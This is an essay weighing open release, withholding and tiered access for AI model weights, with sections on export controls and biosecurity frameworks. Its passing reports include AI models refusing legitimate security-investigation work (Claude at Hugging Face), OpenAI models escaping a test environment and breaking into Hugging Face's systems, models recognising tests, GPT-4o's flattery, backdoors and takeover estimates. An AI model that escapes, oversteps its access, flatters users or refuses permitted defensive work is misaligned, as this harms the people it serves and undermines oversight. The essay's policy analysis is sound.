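The experience of maximum-containment laboratories doesn't show where to monitor for AI misuse. When a pathogen escapes, the harm spreads from a physical place. Investigators could connect the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak to Pirbright because the strain no longer circulated anywhere in the world but vaccine makers still used it. Someone who misuses a hosted model also leaves a trail in whatever records the provider keeps, but someone who runs open weights on a private machine leaves none with the developer, and the first sign of trouble may come from the victim. Inspecting known sites would still help against theft of weights and dangerous training runs, but it would do almost nothing about misuse on private machines.

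## The case for releasing model weights openly

Many people who accept that nobody can recall or monitor open weights still want developers to release them. The largest group to say so publicly is the coalition behind Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories praise models that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but want lawmakers to fund computing and shared datasets and to avoid premature restrictions.

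Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Microsoft rents out computing time, so both gain when more organisations run their own models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models. OpenAI did sign, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models.

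Software companies that mainly use AI also support access to open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that in December the Business Software Alliance (BSA) pointed to benefits across industry sectors, including lower AI costs. However, in July the group had supported narrowly tailored safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security (BSA, 2026).

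Academic defenders are more guarded. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes the benefits of openness, with caveats for most of them.

### Letting outsiders inspect and repair models

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet, and write that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The comparison works only if more people looking at a model find more of its faults, somebody fixes those faults, and the fixes reach the people who use the model. Ordinary software usually meets all three conditions. A volunteer reads the code, finds the line that causes a crash and proposes a replacement. A maintainer compares the two versions and publishes an update, which most users install.

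The benefit of openness for finding faults applies fairly well to AI. Anyone who has the weights can test a model as often as they like and record what happens inside it as it produces an answer, which hosted access does not normally allow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

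Outsiders help repair openly released models much less than they help repair open-source software. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) compared about 1.43 million software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with 1.44 million models on Hugging Face. Where an organisation had published the model, 79.55% of the people who made changes belonged to that organisation and 19.36% were Hugging Face staff, leaving about 1% for everyone else. An earlier study found that outsiders made 56.7% of the changes in company-owned software projects. The model figures are shares of people and the software figure is a share of changes, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. Outsiders discuss models a great deal, but they mostly ask how to get one working, whereas the most common messages about software are bug reports.

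The developers whom Ye and Zhou interviewed explained why it is hard for outsiders to improve a released model. People can't read weights line by line like code, so nobody can point to the number that causes a bad answer or check a proposed correction by eye. Teams can't divide up a model's layers, because the layers depend on one another. Testing a correction can also take more computing power than a volunteer has. An outsider can fine-tune a better version, but it usually appears as a separate model and the original stays unchanged.

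Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares the weights to a finished artifact that comes without its blueprint. Deliberate faults are especially hard to find without the training data. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never see it. In a July 2026 letter about Chinese open models, the Office of Senator Cotton warned that auditing gives only limited assurance against backdoors.

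Once people have downloaded a model, even a good patch fixes their copies only if they choose to install it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

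Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but someone with a faulty web browser generally wants the fix, and so does a hospital whose open model gives wrong doses. A person who wants help with a cyber attack, however, has good reason to keep the version whose safeguards fail. Openness therefore helps more with faults that hurt users than with faults that help users hurt others.

### Keeping AI out of a few hands

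Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so few organisations can make one. If those organisations all keep their weights private, everyone else has to use AI on their terms. Once a developer releases weights, many companies can host the model, adapt it and compete on price, and dissatisfied customers can switch providers. Supporters of open release conclude that it spreads the gains from AI more broadly.

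Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will refuse to do, for every user, whereas people who hold the weights can set different limits. They also worry that many products relying on the same model could fail together. Brookings fears that a handful of closed providers could shape the rules that govern them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who see this danger in the extra scrutiny of open models.

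But a company that receives finished weights still can't make the next model. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models at 3.3 million GPU-hours, or about $6 million at $1.80 an hour. Most universities couldn't afford that, and the leading models now cost far more. Users who stop relying on a hosted provider still depend on a rich company to release new models, and it may stop when doing so no longer suits its business. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that openness will weaken the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing power.

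Openness does even less to restrain governments, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a reply to the letter that Anthropic published. He mainly fears an authoritarian state with more powerful AI than its rivals, and the most dangerous model might be one that such a state trains in secret and never releases. The argument from competition is therefore strong for products built on AI but weak for control of the most advanced models.

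### Protecting users from losing access

A hospital or ministry that relies on a hosted model can lose access to it, as foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. If the institution holds the weights and has its own chips, nobody else can switch the model off. Lasting access also helps researchers. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which leaves other scientists unable to repeat experiments that used them.

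A provider can also leave an account open but refuse the work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is probably the best single example supporting the signatories' claim that defenders need models they control.

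But the guarantee that protects the hospital from being cut off also protects any criminal group that has a copy. The signatories answer that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei disputes this, especially for biology. A software company can sometimes patch a flaw within days. Amodei fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when governments hurry. The Hugging Face case therefore supports open models for cyber defence but is weak evidence about biology.

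Downloading a model's weights guarantees access only to that version. A hospital can keep using its copy, but it will fall behind if the developer doesn't release the weights of newer models.

### If only one country holds back

Many businesses want models they can download, because they are often cheaper and keep private data in-house. If American developers stopped releasing weights, those businesses could use Chinese models instead. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for open weights. Senator Cotton's office cites one estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. On this view, restricting releases would reduce American influence without eliminating dangerous models. It might even increase the danger, since the Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were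 much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds a diplomatic argument. Two countries that release frontier models can accept the same limits. If the United States released none, China might see American proposals for limits as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

This argument assumes that the substitute is about as capable as the withheld American model, in which case withholding achieves little. But if the American model can do something dangerous that no open model can yet do, releasing it gives that ability to everyone, including rival developers. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warns that rival countries could build on American weights to get around limits on chip exports.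 It also recognizes the benefit Hedlin describes, since countries that can use American open models may not use a competitor's.

Every country can also make this argument at the same time. A Chinese official could defend a risky release by pointing to the Americans. The argument's strength depends partly on how long a restriction would keep a capability scarce.

### The marginal-risk framework

Each of these disputes depends on what a release adds to existing risks. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing this added risk, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. Spear-phishing, which uses scam emails tailored to their victims, is a simple example. Suppose a fraudster emails the bookkeeper of a small charity, pretending to be its director, and asks for an urgent payment. The figures below are invented.

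1. Identify the threat: who would do it, how, and with what resources. Here it is one fraudster with a laptop and a list of charity staff.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. The fraudster already sends 10,000 clumsy messages a month.
3. Look at existing defences. Email filters stop 98% of the messages, so 200 arrive. One in a hundred of those works, which makes two thefts a month.
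4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. With an open model the fraudster writes a personal message to each victim. The filters still stop 98%, partly because they check the sender's address, but now three in a hundred of the remaining messages work. That makes six thefts, or four more than before.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. If charities start phoning the director before any unusual payment, they might prevent four thefts in five and bring the total down to about one.
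6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The filters might do worse against well-written messages, or the fraudster might clone the director's voice and defeat the phone call.

The answer in step 4 depends heavily on the baseline. If the fraudster could already manage five thefts a month with a hosted chatbot, the open release adds only one. Kapoor and colleagues allow either baseline, so two honest analysts can reach different figures by choosing different ones.

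When they applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. They then worked through two cases themselves. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, since attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the risk considerable, because open models let people with no special skill make such images, and some of the models run on a phone. So the framework does not always favour openness. But the judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a good reason to redo it.

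The idea of judging openness by its marginal risk caught on quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in favor of it. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Who has to prove what

Under the framework, a critic who gets a model to explain something dangerous must also show that the explanation goes beyond what people could find in a library or with a search engine before the developer has to justify releasing the model. Kapoor and colleagues advise policymakers to consider further intervention once research has reduced the uncertainty, and only if the marginal risk turns out to be large enough. Until then, developers may keep releasing model weights. Weak evidence therefore favours openness, even when it is weak only because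 few people have run the studies.

That rule is reasonable when a government can correct its mistakes. It is harder to defend for open weights because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken restriction, is irreversible. Amodei would put the burden on the developer by requiring safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Comparing each new model only with the last can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each release raises the risk by 5% over what is already available. After ten releases, the risk is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its starting level, although no single release looked alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this problem but does not quantify it. Evaluators could avoid it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023.

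Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework also does not weigh the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding one. A release that adds a small marginal risk could therefore still be worthwhile.

American policy in 2024 followed similar reasoning. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It recommended that officials collect evidence, evaluate it, act on what they found, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence of a danger might appear only after a model with the dangerous capability existed. Closed models usually reach new capabilities first, so testing them can give some warning.

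In 2024 many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. By September 2026, according to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, so an American restriction would now cover a smaller share of the models people can download. Monitoring has also become harder, because frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In Congress, a bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

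Some defenders of openness now want companies to have incentives to release model weights, as well as permission. The Manhattan Institute proposes offering an antitrust safe harbour, a legal promise that competition law won't punish certain kinds of cooperation. The leading AI companies want one so that they can work together against security threats, including theft of their models and distillation, which means training a rival model on their models' outputs. In return, any company that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. Hedlin instead proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery.

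The safe harbour would address a real complaint, that American releases are one-off events that other businesses can't plan around. But strict evaluations would make the release schedule unreliable for the models businesses want most, because those models are the most capable and so the most likely to fail the evaluations.

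## The case for withholding the most dangerous models and findings

People who argue for withholding AI models usually have only a few in mind. Someone can welcome the release of nearly every model and still want to hold back the handful with dangerous capabilities, along with research findings that would help an attacker. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI capabilities could help a person cause mass harm.
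2. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
3. One capable attacker is enough.
4. So a developer should keep such a model's weights private until someone shows that releasing them is safe.

Evidence for the first premise grew in 2025. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. Anthropic had already announced that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with a basic science education to make and use biological weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, starts from that announcement. Anthropic's announcement is weaker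 than a finding that the model would give such help, and knowing biology is different from being able to grow a virus, but the premise requires only that such help is possible.

The second premise is true of weights, as Özcan and colleagues stress, but a released model can still become less dangerous as defences improve. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check sequences and customers much more carefully, and Greenblatt thinks this might remove most of the danger from amateurs. Withholding also does irreversible harm, such as deaths from a disease that researchers would have cured sooner with a better model.

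The damage one attacker can do depends on the type of harm. A fraudster with an open model robs a few more people each month, but a pandemic can spread from a single infection. The number of possible attackers matters too. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. That cost rules out most people acting alone, unless they rent chips or use a smaller model. But Greenblatt worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do.

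The conclusion is the weakest part of this case, because no test can show that a model is harmless. In 2025 several hosted models outscored expert virologists on a test of practical virology, and Greenblatt doubted that anyone could confidently rule out serious help from them. He put the chance that OpenAI's o3 could significantly help amateurs at perhaps 35%. Requiring proof of safety would therefore have stopped ordinary chatbots as well as open releases. A more workable rule would require developers to show that the expected harm is small compared with the benefit.

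### When waiting is worth its price

Suppose a model is worth V to the world if it turns out to be harmless and does net harm H if it turns out to be dangerous, and that p is the chance of danger. Waiting for safety tests loses a share d of the benefit. The tests catch a dangerous model with probability t, and q is the chance that somebody else releases an equally dangerous one anyway. Waiting is better when

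p × t × (1 − q) × H > (1 − p) × d × V

The left side is the harm that waiting prevents, and the right side is the benefit it costs. With a 1% chance of danger and a 10% loss from waiting (both invented), the result depends on the tests and on what rivals do:

| Dangerous models the tests catch | Chance of an equivalent release elsewhere | Waiting is better if H is more than |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 10 times V |
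| Half | 0% | 20 times V |
| Half | 50% | 40 times V |
| Half | 90% | 200 times V |

A pandemic could plausibly do two hundred times more harm than one model's release does good, while more convincing scam emails probably could not do even ten times more. So the argument supports withholding models for only a few kinds of harm, and it gets weaker as rivals catch up. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which would keep some harmless models private. Counting them would make waiting look worse.

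Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, so developers need test results while they can still act on them. If testers find a danger before release, the developer can keep the weights private, but a month after release it can do little except warn people. A developer could also offer hosted access for some months, see what users do with the model, and only then decide whether to release the weights.

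### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimated that if companies openly released models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons, about 100,000 more people would die each year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability.

Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt took COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, as the typical case and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33% or pandemics worse than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many bioterrorists are even slightly competent. A commenter on the post calculated that the death rate from epidemics and pandemics since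 1900 would mean about 2.4 million deaths a year in today's population, so Greenblatt's figure would add roughly 4%.

He then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open release would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% more to GDP than the same models would add as hosted services. He doubted that it would, so he thought that, on an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, releasing such models openly would do more harm than good.

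Even so, he advised people who worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, not to campaign against these releases. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected death toll from takeover and other causes linked to advanced AI at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models could reduce the risk of takeover by helping independent safety research, including work on versions that never refuse requests. They also let the public and governments see what AI can do, which might make it harder for a small group to use AI in a coup.

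His conclusion depends heavily on the size of that larger risk. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open release would offset its 100,000 deaths if it lowered the larger risk by one part in 16,000. If expected deaths were put at 0.02% of humanity instead, the reduction would have to be about 6%. Nobody can measure an effect as small as one part in 16,000, and even its direction is unclear, because open models also help outsiders make AI more powerful. Greenblatt admits this, and adds that openness would have much smaller benefits if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

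He also said he would probably change his mind if a model could speed up AI research significantly, for instance by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or if it could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. He was less sure about models that help experts invent new bioweapons, but thought releasing those openly would probably be bad too. He did not endorse release even below these thresholds, and called it a "unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to take without an impartial outside decision.

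### A non-proliferation strategy

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed treating the most dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They argued that rival states can deter each other with threats, but a terrorist group may have nothing it fears losing, so governments have to keep the means of mass harm away from such groups.

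The strategy has three layers. Governments track advanced chips, which overlaps with export rules such as the one in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Developers guard the weights of their most capable models against spies and insiders. Providers build safeguards into hosted models and check customers who want help with sensitive work. Openly releasing a model with catastrophic capabilities would defeat the second and third layers.

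The comparison with nuclear material works better for chips than for model weights. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Someone who steals a little uranium is also still far from having a bomb, while someone who steals the weights has the whole model. Non-proliferation for weights therefore has to prevent the first leak. If a developer withholds a model without securing it well, the most skilled thieves may be the only outsiders who get it.

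### The American controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Both models were hosted, and whether using a hosted model counts as an export was a legal question. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as unprecedented. The government lifted them in time for Fable 5 to return to public use on 1 July, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on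 Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026).

So a government can withdraw a hosted model within hours and restore it 19 days later, and the argument for withholding supports reversible decisions of this kind. But Americans also lost access, even though the order was aimed at foreigners.

The same month, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

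If that is right, the government reviews only the models it could still recall. There may be a practical reason, since few American open-weight models are at the frontier. But the irreversibility argument implies that open models should be reviewed first. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a similar case but calls a ban on open models a terrible idea. It argues that developers of open models, like other developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

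### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The stated reasons for the AI controls include misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure with AI-written malicious code, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating such code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. It could also restrict models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

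The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on how it reaches foreign users. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that API access falls outside the controls. The fullest account is the ministry's explanation to two Xinhua reporters, Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
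|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Light version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | Covered |
| New open-source release | Covered, but can get an automatic licence |

Technology that is already open-source stays outside the controls, as Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. A developer could therefore need an ordinary licence to install its model on one foreign bank's servers, but get an automatic one to publish the weights to everybody. This is backwards as protection against misuse, but it makes more sense as industrial policy, since open releases win Chinese developers users around the world. Automatic licences still involve some paperwork, so officials would learn about each release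 and could tighten the rules later.

The ministries took comments until 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. In the meantime, MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register covered transfers before making them.

The draft has not stopped large open releases. In early November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a "3T-class" model, which would put it above the proposed threshold. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Withholding a capability keeps most of the benefits of openness, but others can try to train the capability back in. Greenblatt guessed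 that similar filtering of virology data might reduce the biological risk by a factor of two or three.

Beijing may go further. In July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including by barring public release, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier ones and keep the most sensitive within China. Webster argues that the government could already stop any release, so it evidently did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to change that judgment than a fear of dissidents.

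### Weaknesses in cryptography

The case for withholding also applies to discoveries that AI makes. A difficult case arose in December 2026 in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, messages and software updates. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

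On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had restricted access to the findings, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but the statement did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. In terms of the earlier formula, she thinks q is high. A finding is easier to keep secret than a published model because few people know it, but others can rediscover it by asking a similar model the right question.

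Temporary secrecy can still be useful. Replacing an encryption method across banks, phones and government systems can take years, and an attacker who learns of a weakness during that time can exploit it. But the people who run those systems need to know enough to replace the method, so security researchers usually tell the maintainers first and then publish on an agreed date. A pause in research, unlike temporary secrecy, would also slow the search for weaknesses in the replacements.

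The NSA has conflicting interests in deciding how long to wait before disclosing a flaw, since it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and within weeks attackers used the tool to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix by then, but many owners had not installed it, and an earlier warning would have given them more time to do so.

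### Whether the law can reach published weights

Export law deals mostly with transfers to particular people or countries, so it is poorly suited to publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule controlled certain closed weights but excluded published ones. A developer could therefore avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also warned that the rule would give countries facing American limits a reason to move to open-source AI. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that China takes advantage of this gap.

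Congress could pass a law that applies before publication, but it might conflict with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, an American appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

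Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a good claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* falls in between. It accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional but defends safety laws in general.

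Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for most uses of weights, since people don't read them to learn what the developer thinks. But researchers do study weights and exchange them to make scientific points, so courts could easily disagree. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, however courts rule. In American law, such protections usually include a quick licensing decision and prompt court review.

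This matters because free-speech law would reverse the burden of proof. Under the argument, the developer has to show that a release is safe, but a government that wants to stop speech in advance normally has to show that the speech is dangerous. Governments occasionally succeed, as in 1979, when a judge temporarily blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

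### Foreign releases and concentrated power

As with the magazine article, withholding achieves little once someone else publishes the same thing. Chinese models could fill the gap, and an essay in Just Security questions whether closing American models would even slow China. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, and keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. Both objections are weaker while no foreign model can match the withheld one, especially if defenders use that time to prepare.

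Some objections apply to export controls more than to withholding. Controls on open models would make developers check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse, as another essay in Just Security points out. A developer that keeps the weights private everywhere at least avoids that domestic gap. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export rules meant to stop bioweapons from spreading may be increasing the danger.

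The objection about power is harder to answer, because the company that made a withheld model can go on using it, as can any agency it works with. Outsiders can't tell whether officials hold a model back because it is dangerous or because it is useful to them, particularly when the rules for review are secret. Publishing the criteria, letting independent experts examine the model and setting an expiry date for each decision could answer much of this objection. But every added expert is another person who could leak the weights, and an expiry date only helps if somebody outside the company and the agency can enforce it.

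## The case for giving different users different access

A developer can give most people a version of a model with the dangerous abilities removed or blocked, and give more access to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. This is a middle option between publishing the model and withholding it. Supporters point out that most users never need the dangerous abilities. The few who do, such as vaccine researchers and people who defend computer networks, could still get them.

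Shevlane presented structured access in 2022 partly as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that by the time people can see what harm a new technology does, it is often too late to undo it. A developer that hosts its model can still withdraw access at that point.

Shevlane also wanted researchers to get deeper access than ordinary customers. They could have special logins, study copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training, or send in code that examines the model's inner workings and get back only the results. He suggested that a neutral third party might eventually decide which uses to allow. That would partly address the worry about concentrated power, but companies still mostly make these decisions themselves.

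### The NTI framework, followed by one applicant

The most detailed scheme for biology comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers models trained on biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, to make predictions or designs. Most of these tools are much smaller than a chatbot, and many pose little risk.

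The developer first rates the tool's risk from 1 to 4. It compares the tool with a list of ways to misuse eight kinds of biological software, then considers three things that raise the risk: training on new experimental data, producing designs unlike anything in nature, and working across many organisms. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will bind gets a 1. A broad model that covers proteins from many species but has not been tested in a laboratory gets a 2. A tool that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity gets a 3, and one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments gets a 4.

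The rating then determines who may use the tool and how:

| Risk level | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Hosted access gets the looser rule because the developer can still watch what people do and keep the safeguards in place.

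Suppose a virologist works at a ten-year-old provincial university that nobody at the developer has heard of. She wants to use a level 4 tool through an API to see which variants of a local virus a planned vaccine might miss. She can easily pass an automated check of her email address or phone number. Her affiliation is harder to confirm because her department uses free webmail. Under the framework, the developer can also accept a reasonable explanation or membership of a relevant group, and can check an unfamiliar institution's website or other public material.

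Level 4 API access also requires stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or a government identity document, and evidence that she belongs to the scientific community. That evidence can be publications, conference talks or a researcher identification number, so her two papers in a regional journal are probably enough. She also takes a training course on preventing misuse, if one exists.

If she wanted to download the model, the developer would also check her project. It could ask for grant papers, look for evidence that the university supports or oversees the work, or call a colleague who knows about it. She has no grant, but her head of department can vouch for her.

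So she can get access under the framework, provided somebody has time to read her explanations. An automated form might well reject her because of her webmail address, which is why one expert Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted a person involved. The API also suits her because she doesn't need her own GPUs or the skill to set up the model.

Once she has access, the developer supervises her use of it. Even counting her requests would help, since a sudden jump could trigger another identity check. The developer could also screen requests for high-risk pathogens, keep a log and refuse to answer. Carter and Butchello admit that many of these methods are underdeveloped. If she downloads a level 3 or 4 model instead, the licence should forbid her to pass it on, though the developer would struggle to find out if she did.

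Companies that make DNA to order are stricter, and often want signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution for the riskiest orders. Carter and Butchello think software needs less strict checks because it supplies only a design, not physical material.

The framework's main weakness is that developers rate their own tools. A developer who wants many users has a reason to rate a tool 2 instead of 3, and there is no settled method for proving the rating wrong.

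In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) put even more weight on checking people. They argue that filters work poorly for biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. Their scheme borrows from banks' checks on customers and starts with research institutions vouching for their own scientists. That would work well for a famous university, but in the virologist's case the developer would know neither the scientist nor the university.

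### What the companies offer

AI companies now run vetted programmes of their own, with somewhat different rules for biology and cyber defence.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Use of its general models for legitimate biology |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind API | Organisations, subject to an eligibility review | Its most capable models for biology |
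| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense Program | Researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organisations | Free API use for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organisations | Looser safeguards, and in some cases a specialised model |
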